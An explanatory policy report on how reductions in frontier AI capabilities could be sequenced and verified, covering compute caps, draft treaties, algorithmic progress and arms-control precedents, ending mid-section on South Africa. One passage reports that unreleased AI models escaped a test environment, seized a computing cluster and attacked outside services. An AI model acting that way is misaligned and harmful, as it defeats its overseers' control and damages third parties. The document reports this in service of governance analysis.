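# Sequencing and verification of reductions in frontier AI capabilities

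## What is being proposed, and the terms needed to follow it

Reductions in frontier AI capabilities are limits that states or companies would accept on the most advanced artificial intelligence, either by halting its growth or by giving up part of what they already have. Sequencing is the order in which they would take these steps, and verification is checking whether each party has taken them. No states have agreed to such a reduction. By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither had accepted a limit on how much AI it may build.

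To see the difficulty, suppose state A owns a million advanced AI chips and its rival, state B, owns 400,000. Each promises to dismantle half within a year. If both keep their word, A will have 500,000 and B 200,000, so A will still have two and a half times as many. If A goes first and B stalls, A will have 500,000 chips to B's 400,000 and will have lost most of its lead. If B goes first and A stalls, A will have five times as many chips as B.

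B could also cut less than it promised. It might declare only 300,000 chips at the start, dismantle 150,000 of them in front of inspectors, and keep its other 100,000 running in an undeclared building. A's analysts can study satellite photographs of roofs, cooling equipment and power lines, but they cannot tell from these what the chips inside are computing. B also has commercial and military reasons to keep A's inspectors out of the buildings.

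### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier developer is a company (such as OpenAI or Anthropic) or state programme that builds AI systems at or near the current limit of capability. It needs chips, a training run, somewhere to store the resulting model, and researchers who know how to improve the next run. Each leaves different traces for an outsider to find.

The chips are specialised processors. Developers install tens or hundreds of thousands of them in data centres and wire them together to work on one problem. Because chip models differ in speed, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the performance of a single Nvidia H100. Chips are the most visible ingredient because factories make them, traders ship them, and builders construct data centres and power connections for them. A hundred thousand H100s, with their servers and cooling, draw roughly 150 megawatts,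 about as much as a small city.

In a training run, the chips process enormous quantities of text, code and images while a program repeatedly predicts what comes next and adjusts billions of internal numbers to reduce its errors. Further rounds usually follow, in which the model practises tasks and the program reinforces whatever succeeded. The processing power that all this consumes goes by the name of compute, and analysts measure a run by its total of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, of which a large run might achieve 40 per cent. A run on 100,000 such chips for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) therefore comes to:

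100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

A training run of this size uses a lot of electricity for months and constantly moves data between chips. Serving customers also loads chips heavily, so an investigator cannot tell from power use alone what a data centre is doing. After the run ends, the investigator has to rely mostly on the developer's own records.

After training, a model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Copying the file does not alter the original, and deleting one copy in front of witnesses does not prove that the developer has no others.

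To use the model, an operator loads its weights into the memory of chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one running copy of the two-terabyte model needs about 25 of them, compared with the 100,000 used to train it. A popular service runs many copies at once. Public use is easy to observe, since anyone can buy access and try the model. Use inside the company is harder to observe, because it can involve models that no customer has access to. In July 2026, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, several instances of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face.

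Research is the hardest ingredient to observe. A better training method lets a developer reach the same result with fewer chips, and the method may exist only in a few people's heads and some internal documents. Experiments use compute, but many are small. Developers now also use their existing models to write code and run experiments for the next ones, so some of what looks like ordinary use of a finished model is research.

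### Freeze, cap and cut

A freeze stops growth from today's level. A cap sets a ceiling, and a cut lowers what a party already has. Applied to the two states above, the rules give quite different results:

| Rule | State A, now at 1,000,000 chips | State B, now at 400,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | stays at 1,000,000 | stays at 400,000 |
| Cap at 600,000 | must dismantle 400,000 | may add 200,000 |
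| Cut by half | falls to 500,000 | falls to 200,000 |

The cap is the rule most likely to mislead, because the same ceiling forces A into a deep cut and lets B build, while a ceiling of two million would require nothing of either today. A percentage cut looks even-handed, but it depends on an honest baseline declaration, the inventory that each party submits at the start and that inspectors use to measure later reductions. Negotiators could also apply any of these rules to something other than chips, such as the size of a training run.

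### Residual and hidden capability

Residual capability is what a party can still do after it has complied fully. If A dismantles 500,000 of its million chips on time and conceals nothing, a training run that would have taken three months with the full million would now take about six. A can still build the model without breaking any rule.

Hidden capability is capability that a party keeps in breach of the agreement and conceals. For example, B's 100,000 undeclared chips leave it with 250,000 in total, instead of the 200,000 it would have if it had complied honestly.

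The two cases need different remedies. If A's remaining chips are still enough to do what the agreement was meant to prevent, the negotiators set the limit too high. Better inspection will not help, because confirming that A has complied does not show the other side how dangerous the permitted chips are. B's undeclared chips are a detection problem, and lowering the limit on declared chips does not address it.

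Whether something counts as residual or hidden capability depends on the wording of the agreement. If the parties limit only chips, A may lawfully keep the weights of its best model, and they count as residual capability. If the parties also promise to delete certain models, including this one, and A keeps the same weights anyway, they count as hidden capability.

### Where the politics stood in early December 2026

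Employees of frontier AI developers are among those calling for limits. In July 2026, more than 1,300 of them signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated development here means AI systems doing the research that produces their successors. IFP breaks the letter's case into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating this research, that doing so would bring serious risks, and that building an option to pace it is a good response.

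IFP found empirical but quite uncertain support for the first claim. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, while a simple forecast by METR, which evaluates AI systems, is that more than 99 per cent of the tasks will be automated in 2032. It is unsettled whether today's partial automation already speeds up progress. Anthropic's recent Mythos models were on a steeper trend in the company's own benchmarking, but the research group Epoch AI saw no recent acceleration in its independent figures as of August. IFP judges that the claims about risk and pacing rest more on qualitative argument. The letter itself gives no specific justification for any of the three claims.

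"Pacing" is also a vague term. IFP would have experts set thresholds for the research activities most likely to cause severe harm. If a developer crossed one, policymakers would give it reasons to move chips and staff to serving customers, or to research that makes further automation safer. IFP adds that capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today, so its proposal is weaker than a freeze, let alone a cut. The letter asks for even less, because it seeks only the means of pacing and leaves the decision to use them for later.

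IFP reports that four industry leaders have also publicly suggested they would support managing the pace of AI development: Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, two of Anthropic's founders; and Demis Hassabis, the former chief executive of Google DeepMind. These general statements do not oblige any of their companies to give up chips or models. Some politicians want to go much further. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster.

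Governments have moved more slowly. Beijing confirmed in May that China and the United States would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list of outcomes from Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September. The list includes an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes the same two arrangements using Donald Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

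Neither text mentions a limit, and Trump had not sought one. Before the summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Afterwards, he told reporters that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", which he linked to the American lead over China (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

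Even for the incident channel, it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use it or what each side would tell the other, as Berkowitz pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring their major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Reductions would face the same problem, because a government that cannot make its own companies report an accident cannot reliably vouch for an inventory of their chips.

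Expectations for the November meeting in Shenzhen, held alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit of 18–19 November, were somewhat more concrete. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the leaders' meeting on 19 November, is more general. Xi called for coordination against safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, and the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole rather than for AI specifically. Xinhua does not mention a separate session of the AI Dialogue, though The Korea Times had suggested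 in September that the promised "next exchange" probably meant the leaders' own meeting.

On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, although he had previously resisted regulation. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Bessent then told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions. VOA found no written statement from the talks that contains this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Even if both sides honour it, the understanding only governs who gives an order and does not change how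 much AI either side has.

Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint peace declaration in Shenzhen. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the dialogue's decisions. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) lists no commitment on AI in the declaration.

Trump and Xi were next expected to meet at the G20 summit of major economies, due on 14–15 December near Miami according to Gândul's *Trump confirmă participarea Rusiei la summitul G20 de la Miami* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* outlines a summit agenda that includes AI chiefly as a field for innovation, alongside deregulation and energy.

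Trade between the US and China already shows the trouble between A and B on a small scale. China was on track to meet its soybean pledge for 2026 but had made only a fraction of the other farm purchases it promised, bdnews24 reported in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). A new US rule further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day the leaders met in Shenzhen. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, said the Chinese had learned not to fulfil a promise all at once: "They'll do it step by step." Holding something back gives Beijing leverage if Washington hardens its position.

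## What can be reduced: chips, training runs, models and research

A reduction has to apply to something that inspectors can count or a government can forbid. Negotiators could choose the chips a state owns, the production of new chips, the size of training runs, the use of finished models, or research into better methods. The most detailed draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI expects that superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) would cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. The draft includes rules on all five, but puts hard limits only on training and research.

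### Chips and chip production

A state can reduce the number of chips it runs by switching them off or destroying them. If state A disconnects 500,000 of its million chips and inspectors seal the halls, A can still break the seals and restart the chips. If A crushes the chips, it must buy or make replacements. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country without chips or a supply chain might need a decade or more to build the capacity to train a superintelligence.

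The proposal would allow existing chips to be kept, on the grounds that inspectors can track them and check their use, and that destroying them would also end harmless services. Each party would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared buildings. If inspectors could not tell what some of those chips were doing, the owner would have to power them off. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction.

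Even a large cut in chips can leave a lot of computing power. After halving its stock, A could still complete the earlier example run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 18 days if it could connect all its remaining chips. B could do it in 45 days under the same conditions.

Limiting production works more slowly. Suppose chips last five years and A's million chips are evenly spread in age. If A gets no new ones, it loses 200,000 a year and still has 400,000 after three years. The MIRI draft would halt production wherever inspectors could not track the output. Elsewhere, it would allow production up to an annual limit, with room for replacements and modest growth. That limit would have to account for performance, since replacing each old chip with one twice as fast would double the stock in H100-equivalents.

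Dismantling a chip factory is harder to reverse than idling it. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has around 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced logic chips. The draft is therefore stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips. A state that joined, built up its own supply chain and then withdrew could keep making chips for many years.

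### Training runs

A limit on training is a promise not to carry out a computation above a certain size. It is the easiest cut to accept, because the owner keeps its chips and can use them to serve customers. It is also the quickest to undo. At the speed assumed in that example, 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft, in about seven hours, so a party that kept such a cluster could break the limit overnight. The limit therefore depends on inspectors knowing what the chips are doing. It also leaves in place every model trained before the agreement.

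### Existing models

The two main draft treaties disagree about those older models. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would forbid states to develop, possess or use any system trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had passed that mark by mid-2025. Developers had published the weights of many of them, so governments could not realistically stop people from using them. The MIRI draft permits the use of older models and forbids only substantial further training.

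A company can withdraw a model from sale in a day and restore it just as fast. In the meantime, it can keep using the model internally unless the agreement also covers internal use. Deleting the weights is permanent only if no other copy exists.

Scher and colleagues accepted continued use partly because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that existing models could speed up progress toward superintelligence. That judgement is much less convincing now that models do some of the work on their successors. By the draft's own reasoning, once a model can automate much of AI research, limits on training are not enough and governments must also control the model's use.

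### Research

Reducing research means stopping certain work. The MIRI draft would restrict research on methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for spreading a training run across scattered sites, and the design of better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, could continue.

A research ban can at best hold knowledge at its present level, because everyone keeps the methods they knew when it began. A government can lift the ban at any time, and its researchers will have lost mainly the time the ban was in force. Checking compliance would depend largely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

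### Why the drafts count compute

All five are indirect ways of limiting what AI can do. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability itself, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and testing it afterwards is too late if it turns out to be dangerous.

A ban on capability is also hard to word. The MIRI draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but no inspector could safely test for that ability. The draft therefore adds a legal presumption that any unauthorised development above the training limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. Miotti's proposal also bans human-level AI by name, but an inspector could apply only its FLOP limit.

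Developers can estimate compute before a run begins, and a large run needs hardware that inspectors can look for. The treaty must still specify how to count operations, because chips work faster with less precise numbers and a developer might try to lower its total by changing the number format. The MIRI draft prevents this by counting the raw operations or their equivalent at a standard 16-bit precision, whichever is higher. Miotti counts 32-bit operations, so 10²⁴ operations is not quite the same amount of compute in the two drafts.

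### The thresholds in the MIRI draft

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, or above 10²³ FLOP for further training of a model that already existed when the agreement took effect. For runs between 10²² FLOP and the applicable limit, a developer must submit its code, data and a compute estimate in advance, get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10²² FLOP don't require permission.

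Scher and colleagues start the ban slightly below the compute used to train models near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They say nobody knows at what scale AI becomes dangerous, so they prefer to err on the low side. They also want a margin for the better methods that researchers will find before and after an agreement begins. The largest developers would have to reduce their training runs sharply, since the ceiling is 300 times smaller than the 90-day run on 100,000 chips.

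The monitoring threshold fits the rule on clusters. The largest cluster allowed outside declared buildings, sixteen H100s, cost about $500,000 in 2025. Someone could use it to pass the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in secret in around a week, but would need around two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴. Hobbyists would be unlikely to pass even the monitoring threshold by accident, and models of that size had so far appeared harmless.

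### How a fixed cap erodes

These margins shrink as methods improve. Let g be the factor by which the compute needed for a given result falls each year. After t years, a cap C allows as much as a larger run would have achieved with the original methods:

C × gᵗ

With C = 10²⁴ and g = 3, three years give 10²⁴ × 27 = 2.7 × 10²⁵. That is about the estimated size of GPT-4's training run. GPT-4 was the first model to use more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft. The two are comparable only in size, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 and the same compute spent with newer methods would produce a stronger model.

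The last column of the table shows how long the largest unmonitored cluster would then take to match a 10²⁴ run done with the original methods.

| g | What a 10²⁴ cap is worth after three years | Time needed by 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no progress) | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1.6 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 6 months |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 27 days |
| 6 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 3 days |
| 10 | 10²⁷ | 18 hours |
| 20 | 8 × 10²⁷ | 2 hours |

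A small group with half a million dollars' worth of chips could do what the treaty was meant to prevent. It would take them a month at g = 3 and three or four days at g = 6.

Researchers disagree about which row is closest to the truth. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 for published estimates. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists two statistical studies that estimate 3 and one that estimates 6, but their ranges run from 2 or lower to 40 or higher. Its own guess is 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. The estimates vary partly because developers often do not disclose how much compute they used, and partly because models outgrow benchmarks, which leaves few that cover a long period.

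The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It tracks the least compute anyone has needed to match a given level of performance since a model first reached it. Between 2023 and 2025, that minimum fell 16-fold or about 60-fold a year, depending on how the levels are averaged. Its forecast for the following year was a fall of about 20-fold.

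A critic in the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* called the method unreliable because its results for single levels ranged from 2-fold to almost 30,000-fold. He also suspected that two inefficient models explained the result. The author removed them and still got 16-fold or 44-fold, and the critic withdrew that objection. He still argued that the method overstates progress, partly because developers tune newer models to the benchmarks. However, his own forecast for one level implied a fall of nearly 13-fold in a year.

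Matching existing models is easier than surpassing them. A developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance with 3 per cent of its training compute. But distillation does not produce capabilities beyond those of the best existing model. Since the MIRI draft leaves today's large models in use, developers working under its cap might reach the present frontier very quickly and advance more slowly after that.

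### Do the gains need large scale?

The formula assumes that methods would keep improving at the same rate under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt this. An earlier study had found that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations on small models and added published estimates for others, but could explain less than a 100-fold gain.

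Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes using the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets, they estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data account for 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

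On this account, much of the measured progress came from using a few good ideas at ever larger scale. A cap would stop the growth in scale, so g would probably fall. It would also make new ideas of this kind harder to recognise, since some look unremarkable in small experiments. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a separate review which found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

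The experiments used tiny models, which is a serious weakness because, as Epoch AI notes, the result depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI adds that capabilities recently improved during a year when training compute grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han combined training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025 in runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data cut the compute needed 12-fold over the period, while better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The combined gain was only 1.57-fold a year, though they warn that runs this small probably miss many improvements that matter at scale.

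*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute researchers needed to develop 36 innovations used in two leading models. They could have developed half of these with no more than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically. However, he counts innovations without weighting them by how much each contributed, so half the innovations could account for a small share of the gain. His result therefore conflicts less with that of Gundlach and colleagues than it seems to.

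### Lowering the cap or limiting research

If methods keep improving at all, a fixed cap gradually becomes less effective at limiting capabilities. The parties can lower it in response. Miotti expects this and would have them review the threshold at least once a year. A falling cap still limits something inspectors can measure and leaves researchers free to work. Inspectors could also test newly trained models and tighten the cap if the models did better than expected.

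But the cap can't be lowered indefinitely. To hold capability at its starting level, a cap of 10²⁴ would have to fall to 10²² after about four years if g is 3, and after two years if g is 10. At that level, a week-long training run on 16 H100s would be forbidden, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters. *The Closing Window* argues that if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible. Politics could also keep the cap from falling. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days. After that, either the United States or China could block the change.

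The alternative is to slow g itself. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but consider them necessary here. They worry about sudden jumps as well as steady erosion. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut compute needs 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress, and another such advance could arrive with little warning. A different approach to AI might also need far less compute from the start. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* adds the possibility that AI systems could improve their own software in an accelerating loop, in which case a shortage of chips would not hold them back.

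A research ban would have serious drawbacks. Officials would have to decide which work advances general AI and which merely applies it, and they would have to police people as well as machines. How much of the ban is necessary depends on what g would be under a cap, which nobody has measured, because existing estimates come from years when compute was growing. If most gains need large amounts of compute, the cap itself would slow progress and annual reviews might keep up. If g stayed near 10, the reviews would be unable to lower the cap any further within two years, so the agreement would need research limits from the beginning.

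An agreement could also let compute grow and restrict changes in method, though neither draft treaty does this. Outsiders can see new chips more easily than new methods, and enlarging a familiar kind of model is less likely to bring surprises than changing how it works. But capabilities would still rise. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. Three more years at that pace would make training runs 69 times larger, a bigger change than the 27-fold erosion of a fixed cap at g = 3. The parties would also rely entirely on the research ban while building up chips that either could use if it broke the agreement.

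## How earlier arms reductions were ordered and checked

Treaties to reduce several kinds of weapon have set who cuts how much, and when, in different ways. States also had to check whether each party had declared everything. In South Africa, inspectors confirmed that the declaration was complete after the weapons were gone. In Iraq, they could not confirm that the weapons no longer existed, and in Syria they found chemical bombs in 2026 that the government should have declared in 2013.

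### Fixed ratios: the Washington Naval Treaty

On 6 February 1922, the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty limiting their capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that navies then considered decisive. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000 (60 per cent of the American tonnage), and France and Italy 175,000 each (a third).

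Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, each power kept only the ships the treaty named. It had to make its surplus ships unfit for war within six months of the treaty's entry into force and finish scrapping them within 18 months. The fleets would reach the agreed ratios gradually, as the powers replaced old ships. Britain started with 580,450 tons and the United States with 500,650, and the two would eventually become equal. The treaty provided for no inspections, but a battleship took years to build and was very hard to hide.

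At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, Japan asked for 70 per cent of the American tonnage in capital ships. It accepted 60 partly in return for an American and British promise not to strengthen their bases across much of the western Pacific. American codebreakers had also read Tokyo's instructions and knew the lowest ratio its delegates could accept. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, which ended two years later. By then the navies had shifted much of their rivalry to cruisers, whose number the treaty did not limit. A fixed ratio is simple to write down, but it preserves the leader's advantage, so the party behind has a reason to leave once it can afford to build more.

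### Equal ceilings: the INF Treaty and START I

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 8 December 1987, banned both from having ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Both had to reach zero, so the Soviet Union, which had more missiles, destroyed 1,846 missile systems and the United States destroyed 846, according to Atomic Archive's summary, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

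The Soviet Union took years to accept such unequal cuts. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, NATO decided in 1979 to offer talks while preparing to deploy 572 new American missiles in Western Europe. In 1981, President Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled its own missiles. Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983, the American deployments went ahead, and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to eliminate both classes of missile in July 1987. The deployments probably gave the Soviet side a reason to trade, but the Soviet leadership had also changed, so the sequence does not prove that building up first led to the agreement.

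The treaty barred both sides from producing or flight-testing the banned missiles as soon as it took effect on 1 June 1988 (Reagan Library, 1987). Each side had 90 days to move its deployed shorter-range missiles to elimination sites and 18 months to destroy the whole class. Both sides had to reduce their longer-range missiles to the same interim ceiling within 29 months and to zero within three years.

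The interim ceiling limited each side to 180 warheads on deployed missiles, and 200 when missiles in storage were included. The parties counted every missile as carrying the maximum number of warheads for its type, so inspectors did not have to look inside. The Soviet SS-20 carried three warheads, so 180 warheads meant 60 SS-20s, or 180 American missiles with one warhead each. By the final seven months, neither side could lawfully keep a large number of missiles while the other finished eliminating its own.

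START I, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, applied equal ceilings to long-range nuclear forces. The two countries signed it on 31 July 1991 and it took effect on 5 December 1994, after Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had taken over the obligations of the dissolved Soviet Union. It limited deployed missiles and heavy bombers in three phases:

| Date | American missiles and bombers | Soviet or successor states' missiles and bombers |
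|---|---|---|
| September 1990 (declared) | 2,246 | 2,500 |
| 3 years after entry into force | at most 2,100 | at most 2,100 |
| 5 years | at most 1,900 | at most 1,900 |
| 7 years | at most 1,600 | at most 1,600 |

From the 1990 figures, the first phase required the Soviet side to give up 400 missiles and bombers and the United States to give up 146. After that, both had to cut by the same amounts. The phases also limited how far a side could fall behind if it complied and the other did not. If one side had made the second cut on time and the other had stopped after the first, the first side would have had 1,900 missiles and bombers and the other 2,100. If both had been due to go from 2,100 to 1,600 in one step, a side that complied alone would have had 500 fewer than the other.

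### What inspectors could see under the INF Treaty

The two governments exchanged inventories as of 1 November 1987, then updated them when the treaty took effect and every six months after that. Inspectors compared the inventories with what they found at the declared sites, watched the missiles being destroyed and checked bases after they closed. They could also visit declared and formerly declared sites at short notice. American inspectors could monitor the gates of the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk for up to 13 years, because the plant made a permitted missile with a stage that looked like part of a banned one.

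Inspectors under the INF Treaty had no general right to search undeclared sites. In 1990, East Germany revealed that it had SS-23 missiles, a banned type, which the Soviet Union had supplied and left out of its inventory. The State Department's history gives 11 May 1991 as the date the last "declared" SS-20 was eliminated, and that qualifier is appropriate.

Inspections under the INF Treaty lasted for the three years of elimination and ten more, while the treaty's ban had no end date. The inspectors confirmed the destruction of the old missiles, but their mandate expired long before the dispute over a new missile. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* lists successive State Department reports from 2014 to 2018 that accused Russia of violating the ban. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

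### Percentages and "levelling out": the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect on 29 April 1997, requires its members to destroy all their chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that they do. Part IV(A) of the convention's Verification Annex, which the OPCW publishes as *A. Declarations*, sets the order of destruction.

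The order of destruction has to respect each member's interest in "undiminished security during the destruction period", so that no country becomes vulnerable to a rival partway through because it destroyed its weapons sooner. The text adds that the order rests on "the principle of levelling out", which in the negotiations meant reducing large stockpiles towards the size of smaller ones before everyone reached zero. For a time, France wanted to let countries keep a small security stock until late in the process. A February 1989 draft in the United Nations digital library still has the order of destruction in an appendix of papers meant for future work.

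So levelling out did survive into the final text, but the section on the order of destruction does not define it or set a common ceiling. Instead, each member must destroy given percentages of its most dangerous weapons, those based on chemicals such as sarin. Here is how the deadlines would apply to two imaginary stockpiles:

| Years after entry into force | Minimum share destroyed | Larger stockpile, tonnes left | Smaller stockpile, tonnes left | Difference |
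|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 40,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 3 | 1% | 39,600 | 9,900 | 29,700 |
| 5 | 20% | 32,000 | 8,000 | 24,000 |
| 7 | 45% | 22,000 | 5,500 | 16,500 |
| 10 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The difference in tonnes shrinks, but the larger stockpile remains four times the size of the smaller one until the last phase. Percentage cuts therefore do not achieve levelling out, if that means rivals becoming equal on the way down. A separate 1990 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union came closer. It would have brought both down to 5,000 tonnes by the end of 2002, but it never took effect.

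The Chemical Weapons Convention deliberately starts slowly. It refers to building confidence early and gaining experience in destroying the weapons, and it gives each member two years to test its first destruction plant. Each member declares the coordinates of its storage sites and the amount of each chemical, and may move weapons out only to destroy them. Inspectors apply seals as they count the stocks. Destruction must be "essentially irreversible", so temporarily disabling a weapon does not count.

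A country that misses an intermediate deadline can get an extension but must still catch up by the next one. It can also ask for more time to finish, up to 15 years after the convention took effect, or April 2012. The two largest possessors, Russia and the United States, missed even that deadline, finishing in 2017 and July 2023. Destruction plants were expensive and slow to build, partly because of safety rules and local opposition. These problems could explain both delays without a hidden stockpile, and inspectors could observe what remained. A timetable for any reduction has to allow for how fast an honest party can carry it out.

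### Rewards after verified steps: the Iran deal

The nuclear deal that Iran and six powers concluded on 14 July 2015 exchanged cuts in Iran's nuclear program for relief from economic sanctions, and Iran had to act first. By January 2016, Iran had reduced its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to 6,104. It had also shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad, keeping no more than 300 kilograms, and filled the core of its Arak reactor with concrete. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) confirmed these steps on 16 January, and the United States and the European Union lifted their main nuclear-related sanctions the same day.

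Inspectors had continuous access to Iran's enrichment sites and could follow uranium from the mine onwards. If they suspected activity at an undeclared site, a dispute procedure gave Iran at most 24 days to let them in or face a complaint. The aim was to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough material for one bomb, from two or three months to at least a year.

This order protected the other parties from giving sanctions relief in return for promises alone, but Iran had less protection once it had acted. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and by 2021 was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade.

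Iran could expand enrichment again fairly quickly because the nuclear deal had let it keep its knowledge and store its surplus centrifuges under seal. The uranium it had shipped away took longer to replace. Removing centrifuges had been Iran's most easily reversible step. American sanctions relief was even easier to reverse, since that took only a decision in Washington.

### South Africa: reconstructing what had gone

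South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs and had started on a seventh. Its government ordered an end to the programme in 1990, dismantled the weapons without outside witnesses, and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991 as a state without nuclear arms. In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk revealed for the first time that the bombs had existed.

IAEA inspectors then had to establish that the South African government had not kept a bomb. South Africa had melted down the bombs' highly enriched uranium and stored it, so the inspectors could measure the uranium instead of counting bombs. They obtained the enrichment plant's operating records, from which they could estimate how much uranium it should have produced and compare that with the amount in storage. They also visited former weapons sites and interviewed staff.

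The calculation rests on the fact that enrichment sorts uranium without creating any. Uranium-235, the kind that a bomb needs, makes up 0.711 per cent of natural uranium. What goes into the plant must come out again:

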